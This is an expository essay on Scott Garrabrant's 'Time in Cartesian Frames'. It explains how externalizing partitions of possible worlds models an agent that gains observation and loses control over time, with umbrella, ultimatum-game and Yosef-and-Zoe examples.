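# Scott Garrabrant's "Time in Cartesian Frames"

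## Cartesian frames: what an agent can choose, control and observe

"Time in Cartesian Frames", a post by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appeared on the forum LessWrong on 11 November 2020. It is the last in a series of twelve posts, begun on 22 October, that sets out a mathematical model of agency. The model's basic unit is the Cartesian frame, a table in which each row is a way the agent can choose to be, each column is a way its environment can be, and each cell holds the complete course of events that results. The table isn't divided into successive moves, so someone who pushes a button every day for five years makes a single choice, represented by one row. The post addresses how such a table can represent an agent that acts, learns something and then acts again.

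### Worlds, options and environments

A possible world is a complete history of how things might go, and W is the set of all possible worlds. An event is a subset of W, so "it rains" is the set of worlds in which it rains. A partition divides W into non-empty, non-overlapping parts, and can be read as a question whose possible answers are the parts. Suppose W consists of four worlds that differ only in the weather (rain or sun) and in whether a certain person carries an umbrella. The question "What is the weather?" splits W into two parts of two worlds each, and "What is the weather, and is there an umbrella?" splits it into four parts of one world each. The four-part partition is a refinement of the two-part one because it splits those parts further, which makes it a more detailed question.

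A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options, a set E of environments, and a function that returns a world a·e for each option a and environment e. An option is a complete way the agent can choose to be, including how it would respond to different events, so Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, avoids calling options actions or outputs. The environments represent everything else that affects the outcome, including what other agents do. A frame can be written as a matrix with options as rows and environments as columns. Duplicate rows or columns make no difference to what happens, so Garrabrant treats two frames as the same if they match after all duplicates are deleted. He calls this relation biextensional equivalence, in a 2020 post titled *Biextensional Equivalence*.

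Mathematicians already knew Cartesian frames as Chu spaces. The closest concept in philosophy is the decision matrix, which Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) use to introduce frames to philosophers in *Cartesian Frames*. Decision theorists normally take a set of acts and ask which one is best. The theory of frames addresses the earlier question of what the agent could do, and uses no probabilities or utilities.

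### The umbrella example

Suppose someone decides about the umbrella without knowing the weather. Write u or n for umbrella or none, and r or s for rain or sun:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

An event S is ensurable if some option makes it happen in every environment, meaning some row of the table lies wholly inside S. It is preventable if some option rules it out in every environment, meaning some row lies wholly outside S. It is controllable if it is both. Garrabrant (2020) lists the results in full in *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for a talk he gave that October. Seven events are ensurable here: carrying the umbrella, not carrying it, the four events that contain three worlds, and W itself. The agent can ensure "umbrella or rain", one of the three-world events, by taking the umbrella, but cannot prevent it, because it may still rain if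 the agent leaves the umbrella at home. Only carrying the umbrella, {ur, us}, and not carrying it, {nr, ns}, are controllable.

Now let the agent look out of the window first. The environments and worlds stay as they were, but the agent gains two options:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |
| umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

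The agent now controls four events. The new ones are {ur, ns}, in which the umbrella matches the weather, and {nr, us}, in which it does not. Garrabrant does not single out the first two rows as the real actions and the last two as policies made out of them, since the table is equally compatible with a reading in which "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" are the actions and "always carry it" is the conditional policy.

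Intuitively, the agent now sees the rain. Formally, observability is a property of the agent's set of options. An event S is observable if for any two options a₀ and a₁ there is an option a that acts like a₀ when S holds and like a₁ when it does not. That is, for every environment e, if a·e is in S then a·e = a₀·e, and if a·e is not in S then a·e = a₁·e. Rain is observable in the larger table, since for any two rows there is a row that agrees with the first under rain and with the second under sun. It is not observable in the smaller table, which lacks the row ur, ns needed for "umbrella if rain, otherwise none". There the agent chooses without seeing the weather and observes only the trivial events, the empty set and W.

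If S is observable then so is its complement, because one can swap a₀ and a₁. If S and T are both observable then so is "S or T", because some option a₂ acts like a₀ when S holds and like a₁ otherwise, and another option acts like a₀ when T holds and like a₂ otherwise. It follows that when W is finite, a single partition describes everything an agent observes. This partition is the most detailed question whose answer the agent can condition its choice on. For the agent at the window, that question is "What is the weather?"

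This notion of observing gives some strange results. Garrabrant adds a column to the larger table for a meteor that strikes before the agent's birth, so that all four rows end in the same world, m. The agent now controls nothing, since it can no longer ensure that there is an umbrella or that there isn't; the most it can ensure is an umbrella unless the meteor strikes. Yet it counts as observing the meteor, even though it never exists if the meteor strikes. Every policy that conditions on the meteor is trivially available, because m happens whatever the agent would have done. A powerless bystander with a single option also has every conditional policy trivially, and so observes every event. By contrast, an agent with four options and only one environment, who picks which of the four worlds is actual, controls all fourteen events other than the empty set and W but observes nothing of interest.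 *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* defends these results on the ground that the approach is about choices, and that the closest thing to an input is then whatever the agent can condition its choices on. That seems reasonable as a definition, but the word "observable" can mislead, because it doesn't mean here that the agent perceives or knows anything.

### Why no event is both observable and controllable

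The bystander and the all-powerful agent are extreme cases of a general trade-off. If the environment set is non-empty, no event is both observable and controllable.

An observable event S holds either throughout a column or nowhere in it. To see why, suppose some column e is mixed, meaning that one option a₀ leads out of S there and another option a₁ leads into S. Because S is observable, there is an option a that acts like a₀ when S holds and like a₁ when it does not. If a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, then a·e = a₁·e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so no column is mixed. Now suppose S is controllable. One row lies wholly inside S and another wholly outside, so every column is mixed. S is therefore not observable, as long as the frame has at least one column.

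A slightly stronger result follows easily. If an agent observes S and can ensure it, then S is inevitable. The row that ensures S has a world from S in every column, and since no column is mixed, every world in the table is in S.

The column test also distinguishes two ways an agent can fail to observe something. In the smaller umbrella table, the agent does not observe the weather because it lacks the conditional options. No column is mixed with respect to rain, so adding two rows fixes this. But the columns are mixed with respect to carrying the umbrella, so no extra rows would let the agent observe that. It would need to be able to follow the rule "if I carry the umbrella, do what I'd do without it, and if I don't, do what I'd do with it", which contradicts itself in the same way as "this sentence is false".

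Garrabrant took the theorem as a hint of "a sort of arrow of time", on which the facts an agent observes come before the facts it controls. An agent can condition on a fact only if the fact is settled whatever the agent goes on to do, which is what an unmixed column amounts to. Controlling a fact requires that it still be open. "Settled" and "open" are close to the ordinary meanings of "past" and "future", at least for someone about to act.

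It is only a hint, though, because non-overlap between two collections of events is symmetric and does not by itself put either of them first. The direction comes from reading "can condition on" as "comes earlier", which is a natural interpretation but not part of the theorem. The theorem also leaves some events unplaced. For the agent who chooses blind, the weather is neither observable nor controllable, and the same four cells describe the situation whether it is already raining behind drawn curtains or the rain will start after the agent has left the house.

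### Recovering the order of moves from a table

Game theorists have two standard ways to write down a game. The extensive form is a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at the time. The normal form is a table that pairs the players' complete strategies. Converting the tree to the table is routine. Garrabrant wanted to go the other way and asked when one can work out the order of moves and what the players knew from an unlabeled table that shows only which combinations of strategies lead to the same outcome.

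His illustration is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder either 6 or 3 out of 12, and the responder accepts or rejects; after a rejection both get nothing. The responder has four strategies, one for each way of answering the two possible offers:

| | offer 6 | offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| accept either | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
| accept only 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| accept only 3 | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| reject either | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

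If each cell held the full history ("offered 3, rejected") instead of just the payoffs, this table would have the same structure as the larger umbrella table, with the offer in place of the weather. We could then use the definition of observability to tell, without any labels, that the responder knows the offer before answering. With payoffs alone we can't, because the two kinds of rejection become a single world, (0, 0), which appears in both columns. An observable event must contain all of a column or none of it, and because the columns share a world, it must contain everything in the table or nothing in it. So whether we can recover a player's information depends on how finely W describes what happened. This dependence is a theme of the sequence, and an earlier post treats observability as relative to the level of description.

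Garrabrant's other model for the project is Judea Pearl's work on causality. Pearl starts from a joint probability distribution over many variables, which gives the frequency of each combination of values but no information about what causes what. He then infers a diagram of causal arrows from the pattern of independence among the variables. A frame corresponds to the distribution, and control, observation, subagents and time correspond to the arrows. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the plan as applying "reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's, with a motivation like Hutter's."

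The comparison with Pearl sets a realistic standard for frames, because the inference from distribution to diagram is also incomplete. If we know only that two variables are correlated, an arrow in either direction fits. Verma and Pearl, in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013), separate the features of a diagram that data can support from those that "serve merely for representational convenience". Even assuming, favourably, that some diagram captures the independences exactly, they recover it only up to a class of equivalent diagrams. We should expect no more from frames. The table will fix some of the temporal order and leave some open, such as the place of the weather when the agent chooses without observing it.

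Pearl takes the variables as given. Garrabrant hoped to avoid this assumption by starting with only a set of worlds and either deriving the variables too or working with several incompatible ways of dividing the worlds into variables.

### What the frames were meant to replace

The Hutter in the slogan is Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises its expected reward in an unknown environment, given unlimited computing power. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts with an agent and an environment that take turns in numbered cycles. Each time, the agent's policy selects an output based on all earlier outputs and inputs, the environment responds with a new input, and the next cycle begins. The definition takes inputs, outputs and time steps as given, and orders events by cycle number.

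Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. A real agent is smaller than its environment and made of the same sort of parts. The environment might even contain other copies of the agent, which would make it unclear what the agent's input and output channels are. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, whose policy nothing in the environment can alter, and make the common comparison to a person playing a video game.

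Garrabrant keeps the division between agent and environment, which is where the name "Cartesian" comes from, but treats it as one of many ways to divide up W. The same four worlds of the umbrella example support the agent at the window, the agent who chooses blind and the powerless bystander. The hope was that if inputs, outputs and time are derived rather than basic, less will depend on where one draws the line between agent and environment. Whether a speaker's output is the movement of their mouth or the words they say matters a great deal if outputs are basic, but much less if the question is which facts the speaker can bring about. The theory still takes as basic that the agent chooses freely among its options, and doesn't try to explain where that freedom comes from.

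AIXI learns over time because every cycle brings a new input, but a single frame has no cycles and no counterpart to this learning. Suppose an agent's options cover a whole calendar year and it learns a fact in March. To count as observing that fact, the agent would need, for any two of its options, a third that follows the first if the fact holds and the second if it doesn't. It has no such option when the two differ in what it does in January, because it doesn't know the fact yet. The frame's observables therefore include only what the agent can condition on from the start of the year, not what it learns later.

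## What it means to observe something after a given time

The only reason the agent that learns a fact in March doesn't count as observing it is that the agent made choices earlier in the year. In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant removes this obstacle by using the frame for the whole year to construct the frame of an agent that starts choosing at a later time. What this later agent observes is what the original agent observes "after" that time.

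### Yosef and Zoe

In Garrabrant's example, two players choose a three-digit binary number together. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third, and both can see the digits already picked. The possible worlds are the eight numbers from 000 to 111.

Zoe can always pick 0, always pick 1, copy Yosef's first digit or pick the opposite of it, so Yosef faces four environments. Yosef chooses a first digit and one of four rules for the third digit: pick 0, pick 1, copy Zoe's digit or pick the opposite of it, so he has 2 × 4 = 8 options.

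| | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe negates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then negate | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then negate | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

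The second digit is not observable in this frame, because the column where Zoe copies Yosef is mixed, with a second digit of 0 in the top four rows and 1 in the bottom four. To observe it, Yosef would have to be able to follow rules such as "start with 1 if Zoe's digit is 0, and with 0 if it is 1". He can't, because he starts before she picks. If Zoe copies him, the rule also contradicts itself, since starting with 1 makes her digit 1, and the rule then requires him to start with 0.

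Yet Yosef can use Zoe's digit when he picks the third digit, as the "copy" rows show. For any two rows in the same half of the table, some row in that half matches the first row when Zoe's digit is 1 and the second when it is 0. The condition for observing fails only for pairs of rows that start with different digits, because Yosef picks the first digit before Zoe moves.

### Externalizing the first digit

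Garrabrant notes that there are many ways to express this partial observability, and he uses externalizing. This operation takes a frame C and a partition T of the worlds, and moves the part of the agent's choice that determines T into the environment.

The first step is to sort the agent's options into groups. Two options belong to the same group if they lead to the same part of T in every environment. If T is the first digit, Yosef's options form two groups, the top four rows and the bottom four.

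An option in the new frame is a function that picks one old option from each group. Yosef has 4 × 4 = 16 such options. One of them picks "0, then copy" from the top group and "1, then 0" from the bottom group. This is the plan "copy Zoe if the first digit is 0, and pick 0 if it is 1".

The choice of group becomes part of the environment, so a new environment is a pair (b, e), where b is a group and e is an old environment. When a new option q meets (b, e), the result is the world that the old option q picks from b would produce with e. In symbols, q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b)·e. Garrabrant calls the resulting frame External_T(C).

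Two groups and four old environments make eight pairs, but half of them are duplicates. If the first digit is 0, a Zoe who copies does the same as a Zoe who always picks 0. Deleting the duplicates leaves four columns, one for each way the first two digits can turn out:

| Plan if first digit is 0 | Plan if first digit is 1 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
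| 0 | 1 | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| 0 | copy | 000 | 010 | 100 | 111 |
| 0 | negate | 000 | 010 | 101 | 110 |
| 1 | 0 | 001 | 011 | 100 | 110 |
| 1 | 1 | 001 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
| 1 | copy | 001 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| 1 | negate | 001 | 011 | 101 | 110 |
| copy | 0 | 000 | 011 | 100 | 110 |
| copy | 1 | 000 | 011 | 101 | 111 |
| copy | copy | 000 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| copy | negate | 000 | 011 | 101 | 110 |
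| negate | 0 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| negate | 1 | 001 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| negate | copy | 001 | 010 | 100 | 111 |
| negate | negate | 001 | 010 | 101 | 110 |

Yosef has gone from eight options to sixteen even though he no longer controls the first digit. The environment now chooses that digit, so either value can occur and each option must include a plan for both. His original options didn't need a plan for the first digit he didn't pick. Adding such plans would produce 2 × 16 = 32 strategies, but these would give only the original eight rows, with four strategies for each row. For example, "start with 0, then copy" leads to the same worlds whatever he would have done after starting with 1.

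Zoe's digit is observable in the new frame. No column is mixed, and the sixteen rows include every way of making the third digit depend on the first two, so any conditional mixture of two rows is itself a row. In general, Garrabrant defines a partition V as observable in C after time T if V is observable in External_T(C). The second digit is therefore observable in Yosef's frame after the first.

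Zoe hasn't moved yet at that time. "After time T" covers everything from T onwards, and the definition works here because Yosef makes no choices between his first pick and Zoe's. Likewise, the agent that learns something in March observes it after the end of February, if it makes no choices in March before learning it. It wouldn't generally observe the fact after the end of January, because it still has to make February's choices without knowing it.

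### Moments as partitions

If a world is a complete history, each moment determines a partition of W, in which two histories lie in the same part if they agree on everything up to that moment. For the moment between Yosef's first pick and Zoe's, one part contains 000, 001, 010 and 011, and the other contains the remaining four worlds, so this is the first-digit partition. The partition for a later moment refines the partition for an earlier one, since histories that agree up to the later moment also agree up to the earlier one.

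The definition, however, accepts any partition as T, including partitions that match no moment. One example is the partition based on the third digit. "0, then 0" and "1, then 0" give the same third digit whichever option Zoe picks, so they share a group, and so do the two options that always end in 1. Each of the other four options is alone in its group. Externalizing the third digit therefore leaves Yosef four options. He picks a first digit for the case where the third is bound to be 0, and another for the case where it is bound to be 1. This agent observes the third digit and picks the first based on it. The frame is well defined, but no player is ever in that position. Garrabrant claims only that "at least some" partitions represent times, and the person using the definition has to know which ones do.

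Garrabrant calls this picture of time multiplicative, or updateless, and contrasts it with an additive, or updateful, one. On the updateful view, the passage of time eliminates worlds. When Yosef picks 0, the four worlds that start with 1 are eliminated, and if Zoe then picks 1, only 010 and 011 remain. A time is therefore a subset of W, and later times are smaller subsets. On the updateless view, all eight worlds remain, and the passage of time distinguishes them. Yosef's first pick separates 010 from 110, and Zoe's pick separates 000 from 010.

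The updateful and updateless views differ in whether the agent's options still cover the cases that didn't happen. An updateful Yosef has four options left whether he started with 0 or 1. An updateless Yosef has a plan for both cases, which is why there are sixteen rows. The two views can also differ on what he observes. Suppose Yosef could see Zoe's digit only if he started with 1. Once he has started with 1, the second digit is observable on the updateful view, which no longer includes the worlds that start with 0. By Garrabrant's definition, it is not observable after the first digit, because the new options must cover both cases and none of them lets Yosef copy Zoe's digit after a 0.

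Garrabrant considers the updateless view "better-motivated". He gives a reason in the previous post, which concerns observation in general, but doesn't argue for the view in the post on time. When an updateful agent observes something, it assumes that the worlds in which it doesn't make that observation do not exist. An updateless agent instead becomes the version of itself whose choices affect only the worlds in which it makes the observation. The two descriptions are equivalent for true observation. Garrabrant thinks the updateless one works better when an agent only approximately observes something, because a choice can have a very small effect on the other worlds, whereas it is harder to see what slightly eliminating a world would mean in a theory without probabilities.

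### "After the rain" does not mean "knowing about the rain"

An agent located after T may not have learned how T turned out. One reader of the series assumed otherwise in the comments on an earlier post, and proposed that V is always observable in External_V(C). A reply refuted this with the smaller umbrella table, in which the agent chooses without seeing the weather. Taking the umbrella and leaving it lead to the same weather in every environment, so the two options form a single group. With only one group, picking an option from it is the same as picking an option from the original table, and pairing each environment with it still gives two environments. Externalizing the weather therefore leaves the table unchanged, and the rain is still not observable.

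Options in a group only have to agree within each environment. The part of V they agree on can vary between environments, as the weather does here, so the reader's proof was wrong to assume that all the worlds from one group lie in the same part. The claim holds when V depends only on the agent's choice. Each group then corresponds to one part of V, and because a new option combines independent choices from every group, it can follow a different plan for each part. This is why Yosef, in the sixteen-row table, observes his own first digit as well as Zoe's.

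So externalizing T treats the agent's own contribution to T as done but gives the agent no information about anyone else's. Any such information must already be in the agent's original options. If Yosef couldn't see Zoe's digit, and so had only the four options without "copy" or "negate", then after externalizing the first digit he could make the third digit depend on the first but still not on Zoe's. Zoe's digit, the second, would therefore not be observable after the first.

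Internalizing the weather and then externalizing it, which the reply also mentioned, does make the rain observable. Internalizing is the mirror image of externalizing, so it gives the agent the part of the environment's choice that settles a partition. In the smaller umbrella table, that part is the environment's entire choice, so the agent can now pick any of the four worlds and faces only one environment. Externalizing the weather then sorts these four options into a rain group, {ur, nr}, and a sun group, {us, ns}. A new option picks one world from each group, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 options, and there are two environments, one for each group. This is the larger umbrella table, where the agent is at the window.

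In effect, the agent gains control of the weather and gives it up again, but keeps the ability to make its other choices depend on the weather. Garrabrant proves that this ability is equivalent to observing. For a finite partition V and an agent with at least one option, V is observable in C exactly when internalizing V and then externalizing it gives a frame equivalent to C. For the person who chooses without knowing whether it rains, the two operations give a frame that is not equivalent to the original. The new frame describes a better-informed agent in the same four worlds, so the operations don't give the original agent a way to find out about the rain.

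### Time and coarser descriptions

An agent can also gain observations without any time passing, if one describes the world in less detail. The example in *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post of the series, is an AI that receives a number and has to answer whether it is prime. Computing the answer uses a lot of energy and makes the AI hot. It can also answer without thinking and stay cold, or waste energy for no reason and then answer without having computed anything. A world records whether the number is prime, whether the answer is accurate and whether the AI is hot:

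| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | accurate, hot | accurate, hot |
| compute, answer incorrectly | inaccurate, hot | inaccurate, hot |
| say "prime" | accurate, cold | inaccurate, cold |
| say "not prime" | inaccurate, cold | accurate, cold |
| waste energy, say "prime" | accurate, hot | inaccurate, hot |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | inaccurate, hot | accurate, hot |

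Whether the number is prime is not observable here. An AI that acted like "say 'prime'" on primes and like "say 'not prime'" on other numbers would be accurate and cold in both columns, and no row is. If the description leaves out heat, the last two rows become duplicates of the two above them, and the remaining four have the structure of the larger umbrella table. Primality is then observable, even though the AI hasn't changed, because the description no longer distinguishes computing from staying cold.

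In a comment under the post on time, Garrabrant suggested that this kind of partial observability and the kind that comes from learning something at a specific time might be similar enough to unify. A reader argued against this in a February 2021 reply. The reader changed every cold world into the corresponding hot one instead of deleting the heat, which has the same effect on the structure of the table and keeps both frames over the same set W. The reader claimed that no partition V makes External_V(C), built from the original frame C, equivalent to the heated frame. Externalizing never changes which worlds appear in a table. Every new cell q(b)·e is a cell of the old table, and every old cell reappears, because for each old option some new option picks it from its group. Since C contains cold worlds, External_V(C) does too, and it can't be equivalent to the heated frame, which contains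 none.

Renaming worlds wouldn't help either, since the original table has eight distinct worlds and the heated one has only four. The reader called the argument merely "suggestive of a negative result", which seems right. The argument rules out treating a coarser description as a case of externalizing, but some broader definition might still cover both.

Externalizing can also make primality observable. Let V divide the worlds into those where the AI is hot, those where it is cold and accurate, and those where it is cold and inaccurate. The four hot options form one group. Each of the two cold options forms its own group, because they are accurate on different numbers. After externalizing V, the AI has four options, which differ only in what it does if it runs hot. If it does run hot, it can give any combination of answers to primes and non-primes, so primality is observable after V. The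 cold worlds are still in the table, as cases where the AI has already decided not to think. If the description left out heat, there would be no such cases, because a given answer would lead to the same world whether or not the AI worked it out.

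## Later agents observe more and control less

Externalizing one partition gives the agent from one moment onward. To represent an agent passing through time, Garrabrant externalizes a series of increasingly fine partitions and compares the resulting agents. Each later agent is related to the earlier ones roughly as a football player is to a team.

### Making part of a larger choice

Suppose two players on a team pick x and y, the environment picks z, and f(x, y, z) is the resulting world. The team is an agent that picks the pair (x, y). The first player can also be treated as an agent, one that picks only x and whose environment picks both y and z. The function f stays the same. Garrabrant calls the first player a multiplicative subagent of the team. Formally, a frame C is a multiplicative subagent of D if there are sets X, Y and Z and a function f from X × Y × Z to W such that C is equivalent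 to the frame with options X and environments Y × Z, and D is equivalent to the frame with options X × Y and environments Z, with f giving the resulting world in both frames.

The sequence also has additive subagents, which have fewer options. Someone who has committed to carrying an umbrella is an additive subagent of the same person before the commitment. An updateful Yosef who has picked 0 and has four rows left is likewise an additive subagent of Yosef before the pick.

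Let T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ be partitions of W, each refining the one before. T₀ has W as its only part, and Tₙ puts every world in its own part. Let Cᵢ be External_Tᵢ(C). C₀ is the original agent, and each later frame is a multiplicative subagent of all the earlier ones.

This holds because a finer partition sorts the agent's options into smaller groups. Options that always agree on Tᵢ₊₁ also always agree on Tᵢ, so each large group, for Tᵢ, consists of one or more small groups, for Tᵢ₊₁. An option of Cᵢ picks one original option from each large group. We can split this selection into a choice y, which selects a small group inside each large one, and a choice x, which selects an original option from each small group. The later agent Cᵢ₊₁ picks x, and y becomes part of its environment. In Yosef's case, all eight options start in one large group. Externalizing the first digit divides them in half, so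 y is the first digit and x is one of the sixteen plans for the third.

Each Cᵢ represents the agent from Tᵢ onward, including everything it will choose later. Garrabrant considers this "the more natural notion", without saying why, but he also shows how to get momentary agents. If the later agent picks x, there is a sister frame whose agent picks y and whose environment picks x and z. The sister of C₁ in C₀ is the slice of the agent that acts between T₀ and T₁. For Yosef, this slice has two options, "start with 0" and "start with 1". It has sixteen distinct environments because it controls only the first digit, which leaves Zoe's digit and Yosef's third digit to the environment.

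A series of slices can hold less information than the original frame. Rohin Shah, who summarized the sequence in his *Alignment Newsletter*, describes a team in which Alice and Bob can each press a button, and a world records only whether somebody pressed it. In both Alice's frame and Bob's, the environment might press the button, and the two frames are consistent with a third person who might press it too. The ambiguity disappears if the worlds record who pressed. The same should be true of slices of a single agent, so we may not be able to reassemble the agent if the worlds don't record which slice did what.

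### Why control shrinks and observation grows

Two lemmas describe what happens along the chain. Let U be a refinement of V, so that U can stand for a later time. Then:

- every event that is controllable in External_U(C) is also controllable in External_V(C);
- every event that is observable in External_V(C) is also observable in External_U(C).

The earlier agent can control any event that the later agent can control. Suppose the later agent can ensure an event S. Then it has some x for which f(x, y, z) is in S, whatever y and z are. The earlier agent can pick this x together with any y, and S still happens in every environment. The same argument applied to the complement of S covers preventing, and so controlling. There is always some y to pick because externalizing never leaves an agent without options. For example, Yosef can ensure that the third digit is 0 after he has picked the first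 digit, so he could also ensure it before picking the first, with either first digit.

This argument works for any multiplicative subagent, but the argument about observation doesn't. Suppose Ann and Ben decide together about the umbrella and can see the weather. Ann chooses whether to take it, and Ben chooses whether to reverse her decision if it is sunny. Together they have all four rows of the larger umbrella table, so the team observes the rain. Ann is a multiplicative subagent of the team, but she doesn't observe the rain, because she has no option that leaves the umbrella in rain and takes it in sun regardless of what Ben chooses.

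The observation lemma therefore depends on how externalizing builds the later agent, and its proof constructs conditional options group by group. Let S be observable at the earlier time, and let q₀ and q₁ be two options of the later agent. We need a later option that acts like q₀ when S holds and like q₁ when it doesn't. From each small group b, q₀ and q₁ select the original options q₀(b) and q₁(b). The earlier agent has an option that selects q₀(b) from the large group containing b, and one that selects q₁(b). Since the earlier agent observes S, it also has an option that acts like the first when S holds and like the second when it doesn't. Whatever this option selects from the large group becomes the new option's selection for b. Repeating this for every small group gives a complete option.

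The copied selection belongs to b, not just to the large group. In every environment it produces the same world as q₀(b) or q₁(b), and these two always agree on U, so the copied selection agrees with them on U as well. Ann and Ben's division of labour has no such guarantee, because it doesn't come from sorting the team's options by a partition of the worlds.

Ramana Kumar has formalized Cartesian frames in HOL, a theorem prover that checks proofs by computer. He mentioned this in the text chat during Garrabrant's talk on *Finite Factored Sets*, and said the work had recently become public. He didn't say which of the twelve posts he had covered, so we can't tell from his remark whether he checked these two lemmas.

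### Yosef's losses and gains

Garrabrant doesn't count events for Yosef and Zoe, but the game is small enough to count them by hand. There are 2⁸ = 256 events. The natural chain of times has four moments: before anything happens, and after one, two and three digits.

| | Before any digit | After the first | After the first two | After all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 8 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
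| Observable events | 2 | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| Controllable events | 162 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| First digit | controllable | observable | observable | observable |
| Second digit | neither | observable | observable | observable |
| Third digit | controllable | controllable | controllable | observable |

These numbers come from sorting the eight worlds into four pairs by their first two digits, so that 000 and 001 form one pair. At the start, Yosef can ensure an event if, for some first digit, it contains at least one world from each of the two pairs that begin with that digit. Of the 16 ways an event can overlap with those two pairs, 9 meet this condition and 7 don't. An event fails the condition for both first digits in 7 × 7 = 49 cases, so 256 − 49 = 207 events are ensurable, and by symmetry 207 are preventable. Exactly four events are neither ensurable nor preventable: the second digit is 0, it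 is 1, it equals the first, or it differs from the first. Zoe alone decides whether these hold. The other 252 events are ensurable, preventable or both, so 207 + 207 − 252 = 162 are both.

After the first digit, Yosef observes every event made up of whole pairs and controls every event that contains exactly one world from each pair. There are 2⁴ = 16 events of each kind. After all three digits, he has only one option left, so, like the powerless bystander, he trivially observes everything and controls nothing.

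Given the lemmas, Garrabrant describes time as "a sort of ritual" in which the agent gives up control over the world in exchange for the ability to condition on it. In the move from the first column to the second, for example, Yosef gives up control of the first digit and can make the rest of his choice depend on it and on Zoe's digit.

The rest of the table fits less well. Nothing changes when Zoe moves, although we would ordinarily say that Yosef learns her digit then. He chooses nothing between the first digit and the second, so externalizing either the first digit or the first two sorts his options into the same groups and gives the same frame. This kind of time advances only when the agent makes a choice, and other people's moves matter only through what the agent can condition on. At the final step, Yosef loses his last 16 controllable events and gains 240 observable ones, but he has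 no choices left in which to use them. The lemmas establish only that control never grows and observation never shrinks. They don't guarantee that a loss of control comes with a gain in observation.

### Has the order been derived?

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* set out to derive time instead of assuming it. The chain falls short of this, because someone has to supply T₀, …, Tₙ, and the lemmas hold for any sequence of refinements. We can see how little they demand by running Yosef's game in the wrong order, with the third digit first:

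| | Before any digit | After the third | After all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable events | 2 | 4 | 256 |
| Controllable events | 162 | 0 | 0 |

Observation grows and control shrinks, as before. The first and last columns had to match, because every chain starts with the original agent and ends with the bystander. The middle column also satisfies both lemmas, even though it doesn't correspond to any moment in the game, so monotonicity alone isn't enough to identify the true order of play.

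The middle columns do differ in other ways. After the first digit, Yosef observes the second and still controls the third. After the third digit, he observes only the third and no longer controls the first. These facts follow from the frame alone, without labels for who moved when, so the frame contains some evidence about the order.

Defining "T comes before V" as "V is observable after T" fails in the same game, because it would put the first and second digits each before the other. In every environment, Yosef's four options that start with 0 lead to the same second digit as each other, and so do the four that start with 1. Externalizing the second digit alone therefore gives the same frame as externalizing the first, and both digits are observable in that frame. Comparing control instead does put Yosef's first pick before his last, but only because he can react to Zoe. If he couldn't see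 her digit, he would control each of his own digits after externalizing the other, and the comparison wouldn't put either one first.

Shah says that Cartesian frames "do not have an intrinsic notion of time". His example is a chess game in which Alice plays white. By her third move, she no longer controls her first two moves, and she observes Bob's first two. Shah builds a series of frames, one for each time T, by externalizing the first T moves, so he must already know which moves those are. They are easy to identify in a chess game, but this method leaves open how to find the moves in a set of complete histories where nobody has numbered them.

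### Letting the agent's abilities determine the times

Garrabrant was unsure about the construction, calling it his "favorite at the moment". Most of the 16 comments under the post are his own suggestions for further work (GreaterWrong, 2020), and one of these sketches a different approach to time that doesn't start from a given sequence.

Garrabrant proposes considering all pairs of partitions (U, V) for which the agent has some subagent, probably a multiplicative one, that could choose U while observing V. Typically, the finer U is, the less the subagent can observe while choosing it. The interesting pairs are on the frontier, where neither U nor V can be refined without giving up some of the other. Garrabrant thought this frontier "looks a lot like time".

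Yosef's game shows why. One pair is (first digit, nothing), since Yosef can choose the first digit at the start without observing anything. This pair isn't on the frontier, because at the start Yosef can choose both the first and third digits while still observing nothing. The pair (third digit, first two digits), which belongs to the Yosef of the sixteen-row table, is on the frontier.

No multiplicative subagent can choose the first digit while observing something. Once the contribution of the rest of Yosef is fixed, picking 0 can lead to two worlds, depending on Zoe, and picking 1 can lead to two others. Zoe's four strategies combine these in all four ways, so an event with no mixed columns must contain all four worlds or none of them. Varying the contribution of the rest of Yosef gives other sets of worlds, which overlap enough that the event must contain all eight worlds or none. So Yosef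 can choose the third digit based on the first, but no part of him can do the reverse. This recovers the order of his two picks from the table alone, which the chain of partitions could not do.

A commenter asked what "could choose U" meant. Garrabrant had said that the collection of pairs is closed under coarsening, meaning that if (U, V) belongs to it, so does any pair with less detailed partitions. For V, this follows because "S or T" is observable whenever S and T are. For U, the commenter could prove it if every part of U must be ensurable, but at first doubted it if every part must be controllable, because the union of two controllable events need not be controllable.

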